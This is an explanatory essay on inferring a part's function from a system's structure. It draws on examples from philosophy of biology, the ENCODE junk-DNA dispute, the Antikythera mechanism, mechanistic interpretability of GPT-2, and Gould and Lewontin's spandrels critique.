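# Inferring a system's purpose from its structure, and mistaking accidents for design

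## What does it mean to say that a part is for something?

The heart makes a sound as it pumps blood. It produces both effects about equally reliably, but biologists say that its function is to pump, and they treat the sound as a by-product. This distinction is hard to explain. Usefulness alone doesn't explain it, because a doctor with a stethoscope can use the sound to catch a disease early, and the patient may live longer as a result.

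The same difficulty arises wherever people try to work out a part's purpose from its structure. Archaeologists do this with unlabelled objects, engineers with other people's machines, biologists with organs and genes, and computer scientists with neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie most current AI. They tend to start by assuming that the whole has a goal and that the part is there to serve it. How well this reasoning works depends a good deal on what it means to say that a part is for something.

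"What is the heart for?" combines three questions. The first is what the heart does, which includes pumping, thudding, giving off heat and adding to the animal's weight. The second is what it contributes, which includes only the effects that help the body do something, such as carry oxygen to the muscles. The third is why it is there, which is a question about how animals came to have hearts. For a healthy heart, "it pumps blood" is a fair answer to all three, which is probably why people don't usually distinguish them in ordinary speech. Philosophers of biology use "function" in two technical senses, one for contribution and one for origin.

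### What a part contributes

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, began from how scientists explain a complicated ability. They break it down into simpler abilities of the parts and describe how the parts work together. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in an organised sequence. A worker on the line can do many other things, but his function there is the ability needed to explain the line's output.

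Cummins's definition generalises this. Take a part *x* of a system *s*, and an analysis *A* that explains how *s* manages to do some larger thing, *G*. Then the function of *x* in *s* is to do *F*, relative to *A*, just in case:

- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*; and
- *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* to do *G*, in part by appealing to the capacity of *x* to do *F*.

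For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, *G* is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes, and *F* is pumping. This is usually called **causal-role function**, which means what a part contributes now to a capacity of the whole, whatever the part's origin.

The phrase "relative to *A*" makes functions depend on which capacity somebody has decided to explain. Cummins accepted that if a psychologist explained some mental disposition by the steady thump in the chest, the heart would function as a noise-maker in that explanation. But this risks counting too many effects as functions. For example, the circulatory system has a characteristic noise, and the heart gives that noise its throb, so throbbing might have to count as a function of the heart.

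Cummins replied that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability they explain and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts is an important part of the explanation. Explaining a throbbing noise by a throbbing part fails on all counts. He conceded that the difference between a good analysis and a pointless one is a matter of degree, with no sharp line. This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to infer functions from structure, because a person free to choose which capacity to explain can nearly always find parts that contribute to it.

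### Why a part is there

The other sense of function includes the part's origin in the definition. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that "the function of *X* is *F*" means that *X* is there because it does *F*, and that *F* is a consequence of *X*'s being there. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) points out that Wright intended this definition to cover deliberate design as well as natural selection. On this account, making sounds is not a function of the heart, since the sounds don't explain why animals have hearts.

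Later philosophers spelled out the "because". Very roughly, Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, held that an item has *F* as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did *F*, and if it exists because they did. An item can also get this function from the device that made it, if that device has the function of doing *F* and normally does so by producing items of this kind. Her definition covers words, customs and tools as well as organs. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, kept to biology, where the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. The term now in general use is **selected-effect function**, meaning the effect for which a part was selected or kept, and which therefore explains why the part is there.

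Cummins had already argued that natural selection cannot supply this kind of explanation. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that in fresh water expels the excess water that seeps in. Some marine species have one too, although they have the reverse problem with water. Cummins argued that in both cases the organism has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Selection can eliminate organisms with bad plans, but it doesn't create the plans. So the vacuole's usefulness explains why that sort of organism is still around, but not why any given organism has a vacuole.

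This seems right about the individual organism, but it is less damaging to a claim about populations, which selected-effect theorists can usually make instead. Amundson and Lauder quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who defines a trait as an adaptation for a task if it *became prevalent* because it helped with that task. They treat this as equivalent to having a selected-effect function. "Why is it there?" then means "why is this sort of part so common?", and past usefulness can explain that.

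### Where the two senses disagree

A heart so diseased that it cannot pump has no causal-role function of pumping, because Cummins's definition requires that the part be capable of doing the thing. Its selected-effect function is still to pump, since it descends from hearts that pumped and exists because they did. Millikan put great weight on such cases. People want to say that the heart is *failing* at something, and only a definition based on history provides a standard that it fails to meet.

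The disagreement also arises in the opposite case, when a part has a use that it was not put there for. Cummins imagined a stone that falls from a ruined building, lodges upright in a mosaic and happens to cast a shadow that marks the hours. The local people tell the time by it for centuries. The stone now works as the pointer of a sundial, and a visitor who took the arrangement for ancient design would be right about its use but wrong about its history.

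Millikan thought this hardly ever happens outside thought experiments, at least for anything complicated. She discussed an exact double of a living person that comes together by cosmic accident. Its heart would pump but have no proper function, because it would lack the right history. However, nothing remotely that intricate has ever arisen by accident, so she argued that the right sort of present-day properties are "an infallible index" of a proper function, much as red litmus paper is an index of acid. If she was right, inferring purpose from structure is reliable for complex things, so long as they really are complex in the relevant way.

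Amundson and Lauder were much more doubtful about inferring the selected function from the index. An anatomist can measure what a jaw muscle does when a fish crushes a snail, but needs evidence about ancestors and their environments to show that selection favoured the muscle *for that effect*. They held that biologists can almost never recover this evidence for a particular structure. They also denied that biologists need the history to recognise a broken part. A pathologist can identify a badly malformed vertebrate heart from its tissue under a microscope, without any view about what it was selected to do. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because it can be almost certain that a complex organ has *some* selected-effect function even if nobody can establish which of its effects that is.

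### How much of the human genome is functional?

In 2012 the choice between these senses led to a public dispute over how much of the human genome has a function. The ENCODE project (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) set out to catalogue what the genome does. National Geographic's *ENCODE* describes how 442 scientists ran 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell. The consortium announced that it could assign a "biochemical function" to about 80% of the genome. Many press reports took this to mean that there was no "junk DNA", the large share of the genome that biologists had thought did nothing for the organism.

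Scientific American's *Friction over Function* explains that the project's scientists looked for chemically active stretches of DNA, such as those that bind proteins, and called them functional. But a stretch of DNA can bind a protein without affecting the person's health.

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, replied with a different measure of function. If a stretch of DNA matters to an organism, individuals with mutations that damage it will tend to leave fewer descendants, and the sequence will change little over evolutionary time. Biologists call this purifying selection. The paper cites estimates that it conserves less than 10% of the human genome. Graur and colleagues argued that ENCODE's much higher figure therefore implies that some 70% of the genome has functions that persist indefinitely with no selection to maintain them.

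Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, tested the definition by imagining ENCODE's experiments run on a genome much larger than the human one. Genome size varies enormously between species and doesn't track how complex the organism appears; some lungfish have far more DNA than people do. If the experiments found about as many functional elements as in the human genome, it would be reasonable to regard most of the extra DNA as junk, or perhaps as merely structural. If the number rose with genome size, we would have to conclude either that a lungfish needs many times more working parts than a human, or that the experiments were counting something other than functions as biologists usually understand them.

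Critics generally described the 80% as a count of causal-role functions. That may be unfair to Cummins. His definition requires a part to contribute to some capacity of a containing system, within an analysis worth having, and a protein that sticks to a piece of DNA with no further consequence contributes to nothing. Much of the 80% looks more like a record of what the DNA does than of what it contributes to. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares inferring function from activity to saying, after a road accident, that the car's hood has the function of harming the pedestrian and the pedestrian has the function of denting the hood.

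The low figure has weaknesses too. *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, a reply to Graur's paper, objects that researchers can only judge whether a sequence has changed slowly by comparing it with DNA that they take to be free of selection. For the human genome, that baseline consists largely of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new positions. If many of those elements have functions, the comparison understates how much of the genome selection is preserving. The low figure has also changed. *Small Open Reading Frames* cites a later estimate by Graur that 75–90% of the genome is junk, which leaves 10–25% that could be functional, still far below 80%.

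Transposable elements add a complication, because selection can favour something for reasons other than the good of the organism. *On causal roles and selected effects* attributes roughly half of the human genome to elements that spread because they were good at getting themselves copied. These elements have selected-effect functions for themselves, not for their hosts. So anyone who uses the historical sense must still say *whose* purposes they mean. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, further divide the historical sense between parts that past selection actively favoured and parts that selection merely keeps from decaying. They call the functions of the second kind "maintenance functions".

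None of this shows that one sense of function is the correct one. *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* accepts that there may be no right answer, and argues that the mistake is using a result about one sense to refute a hypothesis about the other. For example, evidence of widespread chemical activity in the genome does not refute the claim that most of the genome does not exist for the organism's benefit.

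### The parts of a neural network

In a neural network, what a biologist would call a "part" might be any of several things. The smallest adjustable parts are the **weights**, numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. A **neuron** is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. Neurons are arranged in **layers**, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Language models also contain **attention heads**, which carry information from one position in a text to another, so the model can use a noun from several words earlier when processing the word "it".

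The weights typically start out random, and training adjusts them. The **loss** is a number that measures how badly the network is doing at its training task; for a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. **Gradient descent** is the method of adjustment. For every weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

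new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

It then repeats this a great many times on fresh examples.

Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers, what kinds of component, how they connect), the training data and the loss. With some experimental exceptions, they don't assign roles to individual trained parts. For example, nobody decides that a certain neuron will respond to commas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole abilities. People design the training process, but the network learns the abilities, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. So we can't learn what a part is for by consulting a designer's plan. Whether training is enough like natural selection to give parts selected-effect functions is a separate question.

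Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues describe its reverse-engineering side as breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess. The first step is already difficult because the units that engineers built in are often poor units of explanation. A single neuron or attention head may respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore look for **features**, which are patterns or directions in the network's internal activity (often spread over many neurons) that they treat as standing for something. One way to find them is with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern on the list is a candidate feature. A **circuit** is a subset of components that researchers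 propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

The basic test is **ablation**, which means removing a component, or overwriting its output with zero or an average value, and seeing what changes. If the behaviour gets worse, that is evidence that the component contributed to it, which is a claim about causal role. An observer may not be able to guess the contribution from the goal of the whole system. Sharkey and colleagues mention image-recognition networks that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Somebody who knew only that such a network was good at recognising fish would look for a part that detects fins.

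## How is a part's function inferred from the goal of the whole?

A person who looks for a fin detector in a network that recognises fish is reasoning quite sensibly. The network is good at recognising fish, training made it good at that, and detecting fins would help. People reason in the same way about machines, organs and buried tools, and it is easier to see where the reasoning can fail when every step is written down. The **inference from goal to part** has four premises:

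1. The whole has a goal, *G*.
2. The process that made the whole shapes its parts to serve *G* well.
3. This part would serve *G* well by doing *F*.
4. No other role or cause accounts for the part's structure as well.

Therefore, the part is for *F*.

All four premises could be true and the part might still be for something else, because the best available explanation is sometimes wrong. Premise 3 can often be checked by calculation, or by building a copy and seeing whether it works. Nobody can fully check premise 4, because it covers explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Premises 1 and 2 often go unstated. The strongest version of premise 2 is the **optimality assumption**, that a system is about as well built for its goal as it could be.

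Premise 2 is about how the part came to be the way it is, so the conclusion is normally a claim about selected-effect function. Someone who wanted only the causal-role function could skip premise 2 and watch the part work, but archaeologists often don't have a working system to observe.

### A gear train that keeps pace with the Moon

The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek device recovered in 1901 from a shipwreck near the island of Antikythera. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) describes 82 fragments, about a third of the original, including 30 corroded bronze gearwheels. The gears no longer turn, so researchers have to infer what they did from their teeth and positions.

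When two gears mesh, their teeth pass one for one. A 64-tooth gear therefore turns a 38-tooth gear 64/38 times for each turn of its own. Gears that share an axle turn together, so the speed of the last gear in a train comes from multiplying the ratios along the way. *Antikythera mechanism 3*, a page on a community website for the island of Kythera, gives the train that links a gear for the Sun, which turns once a year, to a gear for the Moon:

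64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.36842

The astronomical value is about 13.36827 turns of the Moon for each turn of the Sun. A pointer with this gearing would take about 18 years to drift one degree from the Moon's average position. If the 127-tooth gear had 126 or 128 teeth instead, the pointer would be off by about 38 degrees after one year, which is more than one sign of the zodiac.

The fraction 254/19 comes from a cycle that ancient astronomers knew well. In 19 years, measured against the stars, the Moon circles the sky 254 times and the Sun appears to circle it 19 times. A new moon occurs each time the Moon overtakes the Sun, so there are 254 − 19 = 235 new moons. Astronomy's *Dissecting an ancient computer* describes how the 127-tooth gear puzzled the historian Derek de Solla Price until he noticed that twice 127 is 254.

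One way to see why the match is strong evidence is to compare how probable these gears would be under different hypotheses:

odds after seeing the gears = odds before × (probability of these gears if the device tracked the Moon ÷ probability of these gears if it did something else)

If the device tracked the Moon, we should almost expect a ratio very near 13.368, but if it drove, say, a moving statue, the ratio could have been nearly anything. If we assume for illustration that a statue's ratio was equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20, the chance that it would be as close to the astronomical value as the device's ratio is about 3 in 100,000.

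The number 127 is also an awkward choice. It is prime, so a gear train can produce exactly 254/19 only if some gear has 127 teeth or a multiple of 127. A maker who just wanted a large gear would have little reason to choose 127 teeth over 120 or 128. This supports premise 4, since the number would be a coincidence under rival explanations.

However, when Price proposed the match, it was weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. *Decoding an Ancient Computer* points out that he could only estimate the tooth counts, because nearly all the gears are damaged and incomplete. Price (1974), in *Gears from the Greeks*, had better counts from the first X-rays, but they still left some room for choice, so a person who already believed that the device followed the Moon could pick the counts that confirmed it. If each of the six counts could be off by one tooth in either direction, there are 729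 possible combinations. By a rough calculation, the chance that at least one lands this close to a given target by luck is one in ten.

Later examination has removed most of this worry. In *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, Wright (2025) regards the 254:19 ratio at the front of the device as certain, although he thinks Price's restoration of the mechanism was incorrect. So Price correctly identified what this part of the machine computed, despite being wrong about how some of it fitted together.

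Inscriptions also support the astronomical goal, independently of the gears. Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets* reports that in 1905 and 1906 Albert Rehm found the numbers 19, 76 and 223 inscribed on a fragment. The first is the length in years of the cycle just described, 76 belongs to a Greek refinement of it, and 223 is the number of lunar months in a Babylonian cycle for predicting eclipses. Without this independent evidence, the reasoning could become circular, because we would infer the device's astronomical purpose from the gears and then use that purpose to infer what the gears were for.

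Researchers have also used the inference to restore parts that nobody has found. An inscription on the back cover describes a display with all five planets known in antiquity, but the gearing for it is missing. Babylonian astronomers had an accurate relation for Venus, in which the planet returns to the same position relative to the Sun 720 times in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so the relation would need a gear with 1,151 teeth, which would not fit in the case. X-ray scans revealed the number 462 in the Venus section of another inscription, which points to a relation of 289 returns in 462 years. Both numbers have small prime factors (289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11), so gears of moderate size can reproduce this relation.

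No such number is readable for Mercury. Freeth and colleagues assumed the designer wanted accuracy, gears of a practical size and as many shared gears as possible. They settled on 1,513 cycles in 480 years, partly because 1,513 is divisible by 17, which would let Mercury and Venus share a gear. I would put much more weight on the Venus relation, since its number can be read on the object.

 The Mercury relation depends almost entirely on premise 2, in the form of a guess about how an ancient designer would have economised.

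### The holes under the calendar ring

A movable ring marked off in days surrounds the front dial. The ring sits over a circle of small holes, which the maker probably used to hold the ring in position. Only about 80 holes survive. Researchers long assumed that the full circle had 365, one for each day of the Egyptian calendar.

*Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) builds on that number. A 365-day calendar gets ahead of the Sun by about a day every four years, so the user would have had to turn the ring back one place every fourth year. People who operated modern working models often forgot. The paper concludes that a craftsman so concerned with accuracy must have included a reminder dial, and it proposes four gears to drive it.

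Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, estimated the number of holes without assuming what the ring was for. They used X-ray measurements that Chris Budiselic and colleagues had published in 2020. The difficulty is that the surviving arc has broken into eight sections, each slightly shifted and twisted. If the full ring had *N* evenly spaced holes, then hole *i* in section *j* should be at the angle

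φ = 2π(*i* − 1)/*N* + α,

where α is the unknown rotation of that section. A larger *N* puts neighbouring holes closer together. Woan and Bayley used 79 holes from six sections and estimated *N* together with the radius of the ring, the displacement of each section and the size of the maker's errors. Before looking at the data, they treated all values of *N* as equally probable.

They also allowed the errors along the circle to differ from the errors across it, because a craftsman can follow a scribed circle quite easily but has to measure the gap to each new hole. The estimated errors were larger along the circle, at 0.129 mm against 0.028 mm across it. Ignoring the difference would have made the uncertainty in *N* about three times as large.

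They estimated that the ring had 355.24 holes, with a 68% probability that the true number lies between about 353.9 and 356.6. Leaving out two short sections and the holes next to the breaks lowered the estimate to 354.08. They found 354 holes about 229 times as probable as 360, and considered 365 implausible. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so the ring may have shown a lunar calendar.

These results count against 365 much more strongly than they support 354. With all the data included, the most probable whole number is 355, at 28%, while 354 has 19%. People favour 354 because it is a nearby number with an obvious use. This is again an inference from goal to part, but with far fewer candidates to choose from. The result also depends on the holes having been evenly spaced. The number is still disputed, and *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025)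 gives the ring 365 holes. But if Woan and Bayley are right, premise 1 of the argument for the reminder dial is false, however useful such a dial would have been on a 365-day ring.

### Ruling a function out

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, used the term "artifact hermeneutics" for working out what an artifact is for. By his test, the claim that an unfamiliar object is a cherry-pitter is weaker if the object would have been a clearly inferior one.

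Dennett's historical example is the cerce, a device that medieval builders used somehow in constructing cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging that supported the stones while the masons worked. A later historian, John Fitchen, disagreed. The cerce would not have been strong enough when extended, and using it as a support would have left irregularities that the vaults' surfaces don't have. Fitchen concluded that the cerce was only an adjustable template, and he proposed a more elegant way the masons could have held up each course of stones.

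The cerce's weakness counts against premise 3, since a support that cannot carry the load does not serve the goal well. The missing irregularities are a separate kind of evidence, because they concern what builders did rather than what would have been sensible. Fitchen's alternative counts against premise 4. His case needs only a fairly weak form of premise 2, because even masons satisfied with mediocre equipment would have avoided supports that gave way.

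The test is less reliable when an object could have done the job, but poorly. Dennett mentions the Acheulean hand axe, a stone tool that people made for perhaps a million years. It seems badly shaped for holding and chopping, and he reports a suggestion that it was a projectile. But it might have chopped well enough, or been good for some other task that researchers haven't considered.

### Do the maker's intentions matter?

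Dennett held that an inventor is just another user of the invention, with no final authority over what it is for, so he denied that these arguments are indirect ways of discovering what the maker had in mind. Somebody might set out to build an alarm clock and produce something useful only as a paperweight. Old flat irons are better as bookends than as irons, at least compared with modern irons. Dennett also denied that "What is it for?" must have one determinate answer.

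On this view, premise 2 is mainly an assumption an interpreter needs in order to start, and Dennett defended it in biology on the same grounds. His treatment of the Antikythera mechanism shows the appeal and risks of this approach. He thought the device was almost certainly a model of the heavens, and said the proof was that it would be a good one. But he referred to the motions of the planets, which the surviving gears don't establish. Freeth and colleagues say that physical evidence settles how the device calculated the Moon's position and phase, but that the mechanisms for the Sun and planets have to be theoretical.

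In 2008 the philosophers Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen argued that Dennett was wrong both about how people interpret objects and about how they should. León and Lawler (2019), in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, describe some of the psychological experiments in this debate. In one, participants heard about an object that somebody had built to stretch clothes and then given to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most participants still said it was for stretching clothes. In other experiments, participants tended to favour a new use over the original one when many people had adopted it. Participants were also unwilling to call an object a mop when its inventor had tried to make one by attaching nylon strips to a stick, because nylon is no good for soaking up water. So the maker's intentions seem to influence people's judgements but not fully determine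 them.

Vaesen and van Amerongen used the "Babylonian batteries" to examine how people *should* reason. These ancient vessels contain iron and copper and could work as electric cells, which, considered alone, suggests that they were batteries. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) report a rival hypothesis that the vessels held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. An archaeologist can hardly consider this explanation without asking what the makers believed.

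This is a good objection to relying on performance alone, but it doesn't show that intentions are always necessary. Some of the evidence against the battery hypothesis was physical. León and Lawler note that some proposed uses required components that nobody had found, and that chemical analysis ruled out others because the expected reaction had not taken place. The rival explanation under premise 4 was based on the makers' beliefs, but chemical evidence helped researchers choose between the explanations.

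Vermaas and colleagues took a middle position, arguing that Dennett had conflated two ways of treating something as designed. An interpreter can assign purposes to an object and its parts without assuming anything about a designer, or can assume that a rational designer assigned them. Engineers do both. When they analyse a buzzer, they usually mean the function its designer gave it, which concerns why the part is there. But after a gas explosion, they may say that a light switch functioned as the detonator, though nobody thinks its designer intended this. This second kind of function is close to a causal-role function.

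León and Lawler defended Dennett by distinguishing a real designer from a hypothetical one. Someone reverse-engineering a machine imagines what a sensible designer would have been trying to do, and this can be a good way to find out what the machine does well even if no such designer existed. They also pointed out that Dennett allowed for historical context. In one of his examples, Martians find a computer chip inside an old electronic typewriter. The chip can do far more than a typewriter needs, because installing a complete mass-produced computer was cheaper than designing a simpler part. Martians who knew nothing about manufacturing costs would look for a purpose behind the extra abilities, even though they never had one.

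León and Lawler themselves acknowledged that, even with this defence, Dennett may have to accept that the vessels were batteries in some sense, although their users had no idea. Lawler and Parente (2013), in *Otra vuelta de tuerca sobre Dennett y la hermenéutica artefactual*, had already complained that his approach assigns functions too freely. They thought that it also weakens the idea of a stable proper function, which makes it harder to say that an object is performing badly. Millikan had a similar concern about the diseased heart.

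Much of this disagreement seems to come from asking different questions. Dennett is right that the maker has no special authority on what an object could usefully do. But the maker's aims, beliefs and costs help explain why the object has its particular structure, and anyone who explains that structure by how well the object performs has to show that good performance influenced the design.

That last step is often hard for ancient objects. Kirsh, in *Explaining Artifact Evolution*, separates how well an artefact performs its task from how common it is. If users keep choosing the better designs, the common designs should end up being good ones, and archaeologists could use popularity as evidence of quality. But Kirsh doubts that this works for societies without large markets. Their artefacts were handmade and few, so there may have been too little variety and too few buyers for the best designs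 to emerge. Popularity is no help with a single object such as the Antikythera mechanism, so the evidence of careful design has to come from the object itself, including the accuracy of its gearing.

### A circuit in a language model

An influential early example from neural networks is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, examines how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". This task is called indirect object identification, because linguists call the person who receives something the indirect object.

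A simple procedure would solve the task:

1. Find the names that have appeared so far.
2. Notice which name has appeared twice.
3. Output the other name.

The researchers found heads that correspond well to these steps. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads attend less to "John". "Name mover heads" then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

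Besides matching heads to a list of steps, the researchers tested premise 3 by intervening on the parts, which nobody can do with a seized-up bronze gear. Working backwards from the output, they replaced the signals passing between particular components with signals from other sentences and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name changed. Their final circuit had 26 heads. When they overwrote all the other heads with average values, the model retained 87% of its original preference for the correct name.

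Yet nobody would have expected all 26 heads from the three steps alone. Heads that continue patterns seen earlier in the text gave the model a second way to detect the repeated name. Backup heads took over the copying when the researchers disabled the main name movers. Most surprisingly, two "negative name mover heads" pushed against the correct answer. The researchers speculated that these heads were hedging. A language model incurs a large loss when it is confident and wrong, so making it less confident might reduce its loss overall.

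Joseph Miller and colleagues later showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that scores like the 87% can change considerably with the details of the ablation, such as which signals the researcher overwrites and with what. The figure therefore describes the circuit under one test, and is not a fixed measure of how much of the mechanism the researchers had found.

The negative heads also have a broader role. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, examined one of them on ordinary text instead of only on sentences about Mary and John. When earlier parts of the model are about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that word less likely. They estimated that this behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect. The head makes "Mary" less likely because the model is about to repeat it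 from earlier in the sentence. Training rewarded GPT-2 for predicting text in general, so treating the naming task as the goal in premise 1 made a generally useful head look like an obstacle.

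## What if the part was never shaped to serve the goal?

The inference from goal to part depends on premise 2, that whatever process made the whole also shaped its parts to serve the goal well. Biologists have argued for more than forty years about applying this premise to living things, even though natural selection favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce. The argument is largely due to *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), which criticised the "adaptationist programme", the habit of explaining nearly every feature of an organism as something that selection built for a use.

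The reasoning they objected to goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the organism into separate traits.
2. Explain each trait as the best design for some purpose.
3. If a trait seems badly designed, treat it as a compromise that benefits the whole organism.
4. If the explanation fails, propose another purpose.

Even dividing an organism into traits can go wrong. Gould and Lewontin thought the human chin was the product of two regions of the jaw growing together, so someone who asks what the chin is for may be asking about something selection never acted on separately. *Adaptationism and trait individuation* adds that the answer can depend on what "chin" means. Sexual selection has probably affected the chin's shape, but the projecting bone may be a by-product of other changes in the skull and jaw.

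Explaining an apparent flaw as a compromise is harder to fault, because compromises are common. In *Organisms and Artifacts*, Lewens (2004) quotes the biologist George Williams wondering why we blink both eyes at once, when alternating would always leave one open. Williams suggested that a mechanism for blinking both together may be simpler and need fewer resources. He may well be right, but someone who can always suppose a hidden trade-off never has to admit that a part is badly designed.

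The two halves of some clams' shells meet in a zigzag. Biologists once thought that the zigzag strengthened the shell, and later that it acted as a sieve to keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin asked why biologists who reject one purpose should look only for another, though they didn't claim that the newer explanation was wrong. Amundson points out that this is different from calling adaptationist explanations unfalsifiable. Researchers do reject particular explanations, but they still believe that the trait is an adaptation of some kind.

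Gould and Lewontin's best example was an experiment on mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash reported placing a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male attacked both the dummy and his own mate. By the third, he hardly attacked her. Barash reasoned that a male should worry much more about rivals before the eggs are laid, when he might end up raising another male's young.

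But the male might simply have recognised the dummy. Gould and Lewontin proposed an easy test: show a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. They suggested that these males had to be more careful because replacement females were scarcer in their species, and did not question Barash's explanation. They concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. If the theory is consistent with opposite results, neither result is much evidence that selection shaped the behaviour.

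### The spaces under the dome

The central dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice rests on four round arches that meet at right angles, leaving a tapering triangular space at each corner below the dome. A builder who puts a round dome on four arches gets these triangles whether or not anybody wants to decorate them. In St Mark's, each has a mosaic of an evangelist, and beneath him a man pours water into the narrowing corner. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the triangles were there to hold them. Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels, and biologists took up the word for by-products.

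Their most convincing biological example came from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher. Many groups of molluscs have a pattern of diverging lines or chevrons, which can appear as raised ribs, grooves, colours or mineral structures inside the shell. Seilacher thought the pattern probably came from how the shell grows. Some clams with coloured chevrons live buried in sediment, and others have an outer layer thick enough to hide the colours, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured those colours for their appearance.

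A few species do use the pattern. One lives on the branches of small colonial animals, where its chevrons help it blend in, and its pattern varies much less between individuals. Another has translucent triangles on its shell, with algae living underneath them. But the pattern's usefulness in a few species doesn't explain why it is found in so many. Seilacher's use of variability is especially helpful because reduced variation is evidence of selection on the pattern, and a researcher can measure it without first deciding what the pattern is for.

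Chance is another reason a part may not be well shaped for its job. Gould and Lewontin put the probability that a new beneficial mutation eventually spreads through the population at about 2*s*, where *s* is the fraction by which it increases an individual's expected reproduction. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time. Harmful variants can also spread by luck, which is common when the population size times *s* is about one or less. So even if a design would have been better, that is fairly weak evidence that a species has it.

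### Did the architect have a choice?

Dennett attacked the architectural example itself. He claimed that the builders could have supported the dome on brackets or squinches (small arches across the corners of a square), as Steadman explains in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*. If so, the curved triangles were a design choice, not an unavoidable consequence of having a dome.

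Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, thought both sides had misunderstood the building. The curved triangles, which architects call pendentives, carry the weight of the dome down to the columns, and heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards. They are therefore not leftover spaces. But Mark also said that the alternatives Dennett had proposed, brackets and squinches, would have worked only for much smaller domes.

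Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that the original claim was about the number and shape of the pendentives. There had to be four, and they had to be roughly triangular. This seems right, but it makes the example less dramatic. The masonry is there to hold up the dome, its division into four triangles follows from the arches, and the surface happens to suit mosaics. A single object can have both designed and accidental properties, so whether it is a spandrel may depend on which property we mean.

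It is less clear whether biology has many spandrels. Olson (2019) credits Gould and Lewontin with encouraging biologists to study how development limits adaptation. He notes that selection needs variation, so calling a trait an adaptation would be a serious mistake if the trait could not have been otherwise. But forty years after their paper, he found virtually no examples of spandrels in the primary literature.

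Some traits may have evolved only as by-products of other changes. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* proposes low internal air space as an example in plants that take in carbon dioxide at night. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model in which selection directly favours the number of mature follicles in the ovaries, and larger brains develop as a consequence. In the later stages of the model, brains as large as ours are slightly harmful. The model shows that large brains could have evolved as a by-product, but whether they did depends on how well it describes our ancestors.

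### Optimality as a working assumption

Dennett also gave a more general defence of the "Panglossian paradigm", as a way of doing research, in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983). A biologist can assume that an animal is well designed, work out what a well-designed animal would do, and then check whether the real animal does it. If the prediction fails, the biologist still learns something.

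Suppose a biologist's model predicts that a bird should lay six eggs, but the bird lays five. To make the prediction, the biologist had to specify which clutch sizes are possible, how each affects the parents' success and how success is measured. Perhaps the biologist ignored the parents' chances of surviving to breed again. Without predicting the best clutch size, the biologist would have had no discrepancy to investigate.

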